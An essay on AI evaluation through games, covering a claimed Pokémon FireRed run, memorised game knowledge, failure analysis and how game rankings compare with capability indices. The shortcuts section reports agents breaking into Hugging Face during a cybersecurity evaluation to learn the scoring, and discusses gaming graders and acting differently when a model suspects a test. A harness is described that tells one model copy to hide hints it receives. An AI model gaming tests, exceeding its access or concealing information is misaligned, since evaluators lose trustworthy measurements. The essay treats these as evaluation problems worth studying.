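Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed* "with a minimal, vision-only harness", although earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. According to a video caption, the model had "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". Anthropic included a 52-second video in the announcement but not the harness, and didn't report how many turns the run took, what it cost, whether the game waited while the model was thinking, or how many attempts Anthropic made.

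The number of attempts matters a lot. A model with a 20% chance of finishing a game on each attempt has an 89% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A video of a finished game therefore shows that the model can finish, but not that it usually does. Even if Anthropic made only one attempt and it succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to 2.5%. More runs would narrow this interval, but *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes the game as "too long and expensive to run" as a rigorous benchmark.

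Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes a harness of about 800 lines of code, designed to give the model no more help than Anthropic's description allows. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns its own summary replaced the history. The game was a Chinese fan translation, because that was the copy Hu had. The run took place on July 13, 2026:

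| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First creature chosen, first battle won | 72 | $1.58 |
| Errand for Professor Oak finished | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First gym badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| End of the run, on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play the opening from screenshots. Hu notes that this was one run, that it reached one badge out of eight, and that Anthropic's harness may have been different. Hu had also refined the prompt through earlier trial runs, so it contained some advice about avoiding common mistakes, though none about Pokémon itself.

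Hu estimates that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum, but the published numbers allow a wider range. The 2,000 turns advanced the in-game clock by about 19 minutes, and a person needs about 25 hours to finish the game. At that rate, the whole game would take roughly 158,000 turns and cost $5,800. In a later post, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu estimates that the run covered about 10% of the story, which would imply 20,000 turns and $735.

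The game probably paused while the model was thinking, although Hu says it ran in real time without pausing. The session lasted 6 hours 45 minutes, and according to the prompt, the game advances only when the model acts. Pausing makes little difference in a turn-based game like *FireRed*, but it makes Hu's comparison with VideoGameBench less fair, because the games in that test keep running.

### Knowledge the game hadn't supplied

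Hu was ready to report a simple success until reading the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing the creature Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It then planned to walk north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game hadn't yet mentioned any of this. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn, and the shop clerk handed over the parcel at turn 219.

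The item's name is the strongest evidence that the model used memorised knowledge, because nobody would guess "Oak's Parcel", though a clever player might guess that the rival would choose a creature with an advantage over Bulbasaur. Hu had instructed the model in the prompt, in capitals, not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. Hu thinks no prompt could enforce that, because even recognising a dialogue box draws on what the model learned in training.

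*Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, August) reports the same pattern in another game. Before the first gym battle, the model's notes already listed the errands that would follow it. The notes also called the game *Ruby* throughout, although it was *Sapphire*, a sister version with different villains. Mistakes like this are useful to a tester because a wrong title is more likely to come from memory than from the screen.

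To check a log for remembered knowledge, the tester can list the facts that matter and note when the game first reveals each one and when the model first uses it. If the model uses a fact before the game reveals it, the tester should still rule out other sources, such as the prompt or notes from an earlier attempt. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which one copy of a model supervises another copy that presses the buttons. The supervisor sends hints, and the prompt tells the playing copy to keep them secret and write as if it already knew the answer. Someone who read only the player's reasoning would mistake those hints for memory.

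The opposite mistake is also possible, because Hu's log contains only summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, and a model could use remembered facts without leaving any trace in the log.

### Asking the model what it already knows

A tester can also check for contamination before the game starts by quizzing the model. Ashok and colleagues asked leading models how to make progress in four Pokémon games. The models were nearly perfect on the official games *Red* and *Crystal*, but got less than 30% right on *Brown* and *Prism*, two fan-made games with few guides. To get past the thirsty guards outside one city in *Red*, the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A person has to find that out by exploring, but GPT-5 already knew it.

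Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, used a quicker test. They showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe its rules. They compared 12 games they had built themselves with three existing collections, including Orak, a set of 12 video games:

| Collection | Games | Games named | Rules described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| LMGAME-BENCH | 6 | 100% | 100% |
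| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The model described the rules of half of the new games, which it couldn't have memorised. Some rules are evidently easy to infer from a picture, so naming the game is a better sign of contamination than describing its rules.

A model may know facts about a game and still fail to use them when it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, quizzed two older models on particular situations in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination on 3 of 10 questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none, but Claude played better. In one case, GPT-4o gave game-specific details in the quiz but failed to carry out the relevant action when it played.

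Ashok and colleagues therefore also compared how Gemini 3.6 Flash played *Red* and *Brown* in the same harness. On the first screen of *Red*, the model planned to trigger Professor Oak's scene by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival and brought the parcel back to the laboratory, where it got stuck trying to choose another creature. In *Brown*, the player has to walk south to the next town to get a first creature, but the model searched the houses in the starting town and never left. It may have lacked knowledge of *Brown*, or its knowledge of other Pokémon games may have led it to look in the wrong place.

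### The failure in *Crystal*

Hu also tried Fable 5 on a Chinese copy of *Pokémon Crystal*, in the same harness as *FireRed*. Hu's credit for using the model ran out after 763 turns, by which time the model had started the game three times and never crossed Route 29, an early path to the next town. It had worked out that it could jump down ledges but not climb them, and it tested the gaps one by one and recorded each failure. In *FireRed*, it had crossed the first route in both directions and finished the parcel errand by turn 278.

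Hu's explanation is that Fable 5 can recall *FireRed* step by step but *Crystal* only in outline. This fits the log, but it is less convincing given that leading models answered quiz questions about *Crystal* almost perfectly. It could still be right, because a model can name the next town to visit without being able to recall where the gap in a row of ledges is.

Several other explanations remain:

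- Route 29 may simply be harder to cross than the first route in *FireRed*.
- *Crystal* is an older game with a smaller screen and simpler graphics. Hu rules out vision as the cause because both games were in Chinese, but the model may still have found *Crystal*'s paths and ledges harder to make out.
- The three attempts weren't independent. The notes carried over each time the game restarted, so one false note could have spoiled all the later attempts. In an earlier trial of Hu's harness, a small model wrote that it couldn't move in any direction, and trusted that note for more than 1,800 turns.
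- The attempts were short, at about 250 turns each on average. Even in *FireRed*, Fable 5 took about 700 turns to get from beating the trainers in Viridian Forest to the next city, although it caught a Pikachu on the way.

Hu promised a follow-up on a map the model couldn't have memorised, and *The Brave Wanderer* reports it. The game was *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026. Fable 5 again had 2,000 turns:

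| | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" by the model | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game while writing much more. Hu also gives the progress as 1% of the story against 10%, which exaggerates the difference because the fan-made game is much longer. At turn 456, Fable 5 stood in front of a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their creatures, and walked on. When a quest sent it there at turn 1,570, it didn't know where to go and was still guessing near the end of the run.

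These results suggest that memory helps a good deal, but they don't separate its effect from that of the game's difficulty. Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game opens in a warehouse maze much harder than the first town in *FireRed*. Hu calls the harness the same, but between the *FireRed* and *Sapphire* runs, Hu gave the model more freedom over its notes and removed advice to keep button sequences short. If the fan-made game used this newer version, *Sapphire* is the fairer comparison. Fable 5 took about 1,110 turns to win its first badge in *Sapphire*, so the gap would be even larger.

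Hu's next planned experiment uses a version of *FireRed* with a rearranged map but the same graphics, language and rules. No result seems to be public yet. A good version would include several runs on each map, and people new to the game would play both maps to check that they are equally hard. If Fable 5 slowed down much more than the people did on the rearranged map, it must have relied heavily on its memory of the original. If it played equally well on both, it doesn't need that memory, and the *Crystal* failure probably has another cause.

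A rearranged map would also mislead the model, because its training data puts Viridian City to the north. A slowdown would therefore exaggerate how badly the model plays a game that wasn't in its training data. Renaming the towns and characters would reduce this problem. To find out why the model failed in *Crystal*, a tester could rebuild Route 29 with *FireRed*'s graphics. If the model still got stuck, the layout would be the likely cause.

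### Shortcuts and awareness of the test

An agent might score well without the skill the test is meant to measure by remembering a guide, using a bug, undoing every bad move, finding a file with the answers, or writing what it expects the grader to like. Whether a tactic shows the intended skill sometimes depends on the purpose of the test, as with the overpowered card in *Earthborne Rangers*. The tester should therefore write down the intended skill before reading the logs.

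Signs of a shortcut include a sudden jump in the score without the usual steps before it, commands that open files unrelated to the task, and reasoning about the scoring instead of the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The best check for a suspected shortcut is to change whatever the shortcut depends on and rerun the test. Lin and colleagues do something similar for models that improve between rounds of a game. After each round, a language model rewrites the player's written advice, and a separate judge rejects advice that merely memorises the map. The researchers then try the advice on altered versions of the game. Gains on the original version didn't reliably predict gains on the altered ones, so the original scores alone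 would have been a poor guide to what the models had learned.

A log may also include signs that the model suspects a test, such as a mention of the benchmark's name or a remark that the situation looks artificial. This weakens claims about conduct more than claims about ability. If a model running a simulated shop writes that the customers aren't real and then refunds them all, the tester has learned little about how it would treat real customers. A model that recognises a test of ability still has to solve the problem, though it may try harder than usual, hold back, or aim to please the grader.

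The model may have noticed that it was being tested even if the log doesn't mention it. It may not have written the thought down, or the company may have left it out of the summary. A tester can look for an effect by running the same task with and without the details that reveal that it is a test.

### Sorting failures by cause

Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a failure that would be easy to misjudge from the score. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was playing *FireRed* in Hu's harness. It delivered Oak's Parcel and recorded this in its notes. Sixteen minutes later, it rewrote the notes, leaving out the delivery and copying in an old goal of fetching the parcel. Once the delivery had dropped out of its history, the model had only the notes to rely on. It walked back to the first town and spent about 470 turns on an errand it had already finished.

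The plan was reasonable given the notes, although the score alone would suggest poor planning. The harness had probably contributed, because its instructions were to keep the notes compact and update them whenever something important changed, and each rewrite could lose information. Hu then let the model organise its notes freely and warned it that it would forget anything it left out. In a run the next day, Kimi K3 rewrote its notes 69 times instead of 160, made them almost three times as long, and didn't repeat the errand. There was only one run with each rule, and the two runs started with different creatures.

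The new rule didn't prevent false notes. Kimi K3 misidentified some roadside trees as steps it could climb and recorded this false claim in its notes as a hard-won lesson. Later observations didn't lead it to correct the note.

Each kind of failure leaves different traces and calls for a different check:

| Likely cause | What the log shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | The model's description doesn't match the picture | Give it the same position as text |
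| Losing a fact | A correct note disappears before the mistake | Restore the note and replay |
| Misunderstanding the rules | Its predictions keep failing but its theory stays the same | Tell it the rule |
| Poor planning | It has the facts right but chooses the wrong steps | Give it a plan and see whether it can follow it |
| A fault in the harness | It chooses a sensible action that has no effect | Carry out the action by hand |

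Misreading the screen was a common cause of failure in *GameBoyWorlds*, where Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 49.3% of 500 short tasks across ten games. Ashok and colleagues had Claude Code sort the failures and checked some of the labels by hand. Gemini often misjudged where things were on the screen, failed to line its character up with an object, or pressed a button at the wrong moment.

ARC Prize used a similar method to find out why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. It collected 160 replays of the public games, with the models' reasoning, and wrote a correct strategy for each game. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code compared the reasoning with that strategy, first within each game and then across games and models, and a person checked the findings. The strategies are important because a reader who doesn't know the solution can easily believe a confident but wrong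 explanation in a log.

Both models made three kinds of mistake:

- They saw what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 6 that one key turned a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then pour, to copy the target picture.
- They mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game *Breakout*. Here knowledge from training made the model play worse.
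- They won a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on that game.

The models also differed in ways that their scores don't show. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, both noticed that objects moved as mirror images. Opus 4.7 used this to finish the first level, while GPT-5.5 went on to consider other theories, including *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi.

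The shared mistakes are better established than this difference. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that encouraged it to explain how it interpreted the game. That mode may have led GPT-5.5 to list more theories. The analysis also doesn't count each kind of mistake, so we can't tell which kind lost the most points. Newer models have since learned to play these games well.

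### What the *FireRed* result supports

After these checks, the tester can say how well the evidence supports each version of the claim:

| Claim about Fable 5 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It can play the opening of *FireRed* from screenshots | Strong. There is a complete public log, and it did at least as well in *Sapphire*. |
| It can finish *FireRed* from screenshots | Moderate. Anthropic reports it, but the outside run stopped at Route 3. |
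| It usually finishes *FireRed* | Very weak. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts it made. |
| It uses remembered knowledge of the game | Strong. It named the parcel 141 turns early. |
| It plays unfamiliar games as well as *FireRed* | The evidence points the other way, but the games differed in difficulty. |

Anthropic could strengthen the evidence for a full playthrough with little effort by publishing the log, the harness and the number of attempts. Testing the model on the rearranged map would take more work, but it would give the best evidence of how much Fable 5 relied on memory.

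## Comparing the rankings with headline scores

Games and agent tasks rank models in much the same order as the indices do when the models range from weak to strong. Among the few models at the top, the rankings often differ. Some of these disagreements reflect real differences in ability, but others come from the harness, the settings or luck, and a ranking alone doesn't show which.

### Where the indices stood in late 2026

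Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on October 27, and Epoch AI published scores for its own index four days earlier. Four models appear in both:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index v5 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 166 |

The order is the same, apart from a tie at the top of Epoch's list.

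In September, the two indices ranked different models first. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Astra at 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 164. If Astra had won a game that month, the result would have matched Epoch's ranking but reversed Artificial Analysis's. Anyone who reports a reversal should therefore name the index and its version.

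Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by November 17. GPT-6.2 Astra followed with about 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57.

### Calculating a rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties,

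ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1.

Artificial Analysis also published two other results for three of these models in the November article. AA-Robotics tests how well a model can understand, plan and act in the physical world. In AA-3D, models build interactive 3D scenes and people rate them. The ranks below count only these three models:

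| Model | Index rank | AA-Robotics score and rank | d² | AA-3D score and rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 75 (3rd) | 4 | 1271 (2nd) | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 79 (1st) | 1 | 1318 (1st) | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3 | 78 (2nd) | 1 | 1259 (3rd) | 0 |

For AA-Robotics, the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. For AA-3D, they add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. These figures are little evidence that robotics performance falls with general ability or that 3D performance rises with it, because three models can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give −0.5 or lower.

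Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders (4%) have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking. Even with five models, then, two rankings must agree almost perfectly before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Why agreement fades at the top

Suppose that models differ in ability with a standard deviation of *s* index points, and that luck and game-specific skill together add noise equal to *e* index points. The correlation between ability and the game result is then

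r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a long list of models has a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation is 0.9, the noise must be about 4.8 points. Five leading models in October (the four in the first table and Fable 5.1, which scored 166) have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points on Epoch's index. With the same game and noise, the correlation among them would be 1.4 / √(1.4² + 4.8²), or 0.28. The game is as good a test as before, but these models are too close together for it to rank them.

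The same thing happens in real results. With the harness from *LMGAME-BENCH*, the rank correlation between *Sokoban* and *Tetris* is 0.85 across all 13 models. It drops to 0.4 for the four best *Sokoban* players (o3, Grok 3 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Of these four, the last three averaged 21.3, 25.3 and 23.3 at *Tetris* over three runs each, with standard deviations above 7 for two of them.

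Saturation adds to the problem. *a benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple statistical model to convert a single benchmark score into an estimate on Epoch's scale. One score gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because a nearly saturated benchmark hardly responds to further improvement. The post warns against relying on the exact curves. AA-Robotics may already have this problem, since the leading models can do most of its basic tasks and Artificial Analysis is adding harder ones.

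### Dialogue games and question sets

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared static benchmarks and games directly in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*. They tested eight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, drawn from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Falcon 3). All eight are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

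The static tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BBH, a mixture of reasoning problems. The games came from the clembench collection. In *Taboo*, one player gets another to guess a word without using forbidden words. In the *Reference Game*, a player describes one of three grids so that a partner can pick it out. In *Private/Shared*, the model plays a customer going through a form with a service agent, and after each turn it must identify which information the agent already has.

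The games separated the models more clearly than the static benchmarks did. Going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one raised scores by a larger factor on most of the games than on MMLU or BBH. The large Llama and the large Qwen had nearly the same scores on the static benchmarks but very different scores on several games, including *Private/Shared*. The researchers conclude that a model's ability to use language in conversation depends on more than its size.

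A wide gap doesn't always mean that a test measures the intended skill better, though. A model's clembench score depends on how well it plays and how many games it completes. The models' scores on a separate instruction-following test also correlated with their game scores, at between 0.62 and 0.76. Some of the gap may therefore come from models breaking the rules or the required format, like the illegal moves that decide many chess games.

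The second half of the study asks which abilities go with each format. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T₁) × (P + Q + T₂))

P is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ correct for ties. Eight models make 28 pairs. If one pair is in the opposite order and there are no ties, τ is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. With seven such pairs, τ is 0.5.

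| Ability tested separately | MMLU | BBH | *Private/Shared* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Understanding implied meaning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.98 |

In the emotional intelligence test, the model reads a short dialogue and rates what a character feels. Scores on this test correlate so strongly with scores on *Private/Shared* that luck is an unlikely explanation. The correlation makes some sense, since both tasks involve keeping track of another person's state of mind. Across the games as a group, models that scored higher on causal and logical reasoning also tended to play better.

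The finding on working memory is less certain. Momentè and colleagues report that working memory correlates significantly only with games. But its correlation is 0.62 with the game *Private/Shared* and 0.5 with MMLU, a difference too small to mean much with eight models. They also compared eleven abilities with seven tests, and about four of those 77 correlations would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They call this part of the analysis speculative. The models were small by today's standards and answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would rank.

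### What video games share with other benchmarks

*LMGAME-BENCH* looked for similar links between video games and 20 established benchmarks, using eight models from early 2025. *Sokoban* scores correlated with maths and coding scores. *Tetris* and *2048* scores correlated with scores on pattern puzzles such as the New York Times' *Connections*, *Candy Crush* scores with coding scores, and scores on the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* with those on a language test. The analysis left out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores varied too much from run to run.

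These pairings are plausible, but five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, each based on eight models. Some would look strong by accident.

The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five groups of scores, covering language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The predictions matched the rankings well for *Sokoban* (a correlation of 0.93), *Candy Crush* (0.86), *Ace Attorney* (0.85) and *Tetris* (0.83), but poorly for *Super Mario Bros.* (0.30) and *2048* (0.25). However, a formula with five weights and a constant can closely fit the rankings of eight models even if the weights mean little. Predicting the results of models that weren't used to set the weights would be a better check.

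Memorization can also create a link between game scores and benchmark scores. The script of *Ace Attorney* is online, and models whose output more closely resembled fans' transcripts tended to score higher. When the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason, similarity to the transcripts no longer correlated with score, and models that reasoned better ranked higher. The researchers also asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* back in order. A few did moderately well, but those models weren't better at playing the game.

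Correlations can't show whether practising a game makes a model better at anything else, so *LMGAME-BENCH* tested this by training. The researchers took one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained one copy on a simplified *Sokoban* and another on a simplified *Tetris*. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Before training | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
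| *Sokoban*, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| *Tetris*, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (planning), in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (coding) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The copy trained on *Sokoban* got better at *Tetris*, two versions of Blocksworld and shopping on a simulated website. It didn't get better at maths, where it had little room to improve, and it got worse at coding. So *Sokoban* rankings may correlate with maths and coding rankings across models even though practising *Sokoban* doesn't improve either skill. This could happen if developers improve all these skills together when they build a stronger model.

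The planning gain may also be narrower than it looks, because it appears in the 1D and 2D versions of Blocksworld but not in the text version. The model may have learned to read grids more than to plan. All the tests also used the same prompt format as the training, which could have helped the trained copies.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* predicts models' mathematics scores from skills estimated from their TextArena matches. This is some evidence for a broad ability, because TextArena's games don't require solving maths problems. But the 57 models vary widely in overall strength, and across such a range almost any decent measure of that strength would predict maths scores to some extent. A harder test would be whether the game skills improve a prediction that already includes each model's index value.

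### Above and below the trend line

Epoch AI publishes a chart that makes this kind of comparison for EBR-bench, its test based on *Earthborne Rangers*. It plots each model's score against its index value and draws a line through the scores the index would predict. A model above the line plays better than its general ability implies, and a model below it plays worse. The useful number is the distance from the line:

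difference = actual score − score predicted from the index

If the index predicts that a model will complete 45% of the 21 objectives (about 9.5) and the model completes 60% (about 12.6), it has completed about three more objectives than predicted.

A change of settings can move a model almost that far. Changing only the timing of history summaries shifted GPT-5.5's score by 2.8 objectives, which could have moved it across a nearby line. Epoch also keeps the better of two settings for older models, which raises their points on the chart a little.

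The chart shows only GPT-6 Astra's score without the banned card. Its perfect scores from before the ban had to be above the line, because the index formula always predicts less than 100%.

The chart slightly understates such differences because EBR-bench is one of the benchmarks in the index. Unusually good play raises a model's index value, and with it the score the index predicts. The effect is probably small, since the index includes dozens of other benchmarks. It matters more in comparisons between an agent test and the Artificial Analysis index, because agent tasks make up 60% of that index. Ideally, the comparison would use a version of the index that excludes the test.

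### Five recent reversals

| Date (2026) | Index scores | Interactive result |
|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol level at 61 (Artificial Analysis) | ARC-AGI-3: Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168 (Epoch) | *Slay the Spire*, hardest setting: Sol 20%, Astra 17% |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 (Artificial Analysis) | *Mindustry*: Sol's team won 6 of 7 games |
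| October | GPT-6.1 Sol 55, Gemini 4 Argon 50 (Artificial Analysis) | *Minecraft*: Argon's team finished the game, Sol's team failed to build a thriving settlement |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis) | Astra first in several interactive tests |

For each of these, a tester should consider a real difference in ability, the harness, memory, refusals, settings and chance.

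Chance can't plausibly explain the 55-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference in harness can't explain it either, because ARC Prize ran both models with its minimal harness. Refusals are an unlikely cause, since the tasks are abstract puzzles. Training on similar games remains a possible explanation, though nobody has shown that it happened.

Epoch's index put the two models four points apart, at 166 and 162. On the older ARC-AGI benchmark, which has a slope of 0.21, a four-point gain would lift a model from 50% to about 70%. At that slope, a model would need to gain about 14 points to get from 7.8% to 62.7%, although ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule exaggerates gains of this kind because it squares efficiency. Astra also did far better than earlier models on EBR-bench, though much of that improvement came from a single card. A real improvement at learning unfamiliar games seems the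 best explanation, and Epoch's index did not reflect it.

The difference between Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol is probably noise. A tester would need about 2,600 runs of each model to reliably detect a true difference between win rates of 17% and 20%. The one-point index gap is just as uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the other models it tested won almost none of their runs at this setting, which is more informative than the gap between these two.

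**GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.** *Agents in Games* (2026), from the American start-up investor Y Combinator, describes experiments with large teams of agents in *Minecraft* and in *Mindustry*, a strategy game about building and defending factories. *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments from 凤凰网, gives the result of the *Mindustry* match, in which each side had 50 agents. The GPT agents split the work into small parts and sent messages constantly, while the Claude agents behaved more as if they had a single leader and reached decisions by consensus.

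Two equally strong teams would finish a seven-game series 6–1 or 7–0, in favor of either, one time in eight, so the result could be due to chance. *Mindustry* also runs in real time, so a team could have won games by replying faster rather than by planning better.

Ten agents from each company also played Bed Wars, a team combat game in *Minecraft*. When a faulty tool kept agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. This apparent difference in persistence emerged only because of the fault in the harness. The Claude side also played more defensively. The report mentions no refusals, but a model can be reluctant to attack without refusing to play, and its score would then partly reflect its style. Running fifty games with the tool repaired and a pause between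 decisions would help show how much these factors affected the result.

**GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.** *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. In the other experiment, 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to "build a thriving civilization" and spent them in crowded shelters, rationing food and issuing permits.

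Both groups controlled their characters through the same code library, Mineflayer, but little else matches. One group had a definite goal and the other an open one. Argon's team played on Easy difficulty and had nine times as long. The Sol agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, against 229 for Argon's team in the whole run, perhaps because 50 agents need more coordination than four. Each experiment also seems to rest on a single run. So it's too early to call this a reversal between the models, but it would be one if Argon still did better after the two swapped set-ups.

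**Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.** Besides leading AA-Robotics and AA-3D, Astra ranked first in November on KradleBench, a *Minecraft* benchmark, although a human player was still well ahead in combat. Kan and colleagues also ranked it first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

Luck could explain any one of these results, but it is less likely to explain all four. However, these four results are a selection, and someone who listed only the tests that Fable 5.2 won could make an equally good case for it, since it leads an index of nine evaluations. The harness is unlikely to explain the AA-Robotics and AA-3D results, because one firm tested both models, but it could matter in *Minecraft*, where models depend heavily on their tools. Knowledge of *Minecraft* from training probably helps both models, since so much writing about the game is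 online.

Testers should check for refusals whenever a test covers security or biology, as GDPx does. Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from answering some tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, and such a model will rank lower if blocked tasks count as failures than if they are left out. A buyer who needs the work done can reasonably count them as failures, while a tester measuring ability can reasonably leave them out.

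### The case for one general ability

Epoch AI's index is based on the assumption that a single number can summarise a model, much as an IQ score does for a person. The best evidence for this is how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If maths, coding and general knowledge were separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

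The true agreement is probably closer, because measurement error weakens correlations. If repeated runs of each benchmark correlated at 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.73 would correspond to about 0.81 between error-free scores.

People who favour this view can also explain most reversals. The leading models are a few points apart, testers use different harnesses and few runs, and surprising results attract attention. On this account, the order of the top models in any game is largely noise, and the index order would return if a tester repeated the games enough times in a fair harness. The stronger models do tend to perform well across very different interactive tests. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were practically tied at writing programs that play *StarCraft*, and in October they shared first place on Epoch's index.

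### The case for separate skills

A correlation of 0.73 means that one benchmark's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in another's (0.73² = 0.53), leaving the other half unexplained. The correlation between chess and poker in Game Arena was only 0.16, although that came from just ten models.

Time can also produce a correlation without any shared ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, those who read better also tend to run faster, because both skills improve with age. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, because companies work on maths, coding, vision and computer use at the same time. A list covering several years of models will therefore show high correlations even if each skill develops separately. It is fairer to compare models released within a few months of each other, and the order of those models keeps changing.

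Epoch itself publishes separate indices for some fields. A maths index of 170 means that the model does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general index of 170. Lee gives these scores from September:

| Model | General | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Other testers have also found Astra weaker at software engineering than its general results suggest, so the three-point gap is unlikely to be noise. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 67 on its index of coding agents in September, behind Fable 5.1 with 70. In November, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained about five points on the general index and none on the coding one. Kan and colleagues, who put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, call it bad at software engineering. In all, three organisations have found this weakness,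 using different tasks and two versions of the model.

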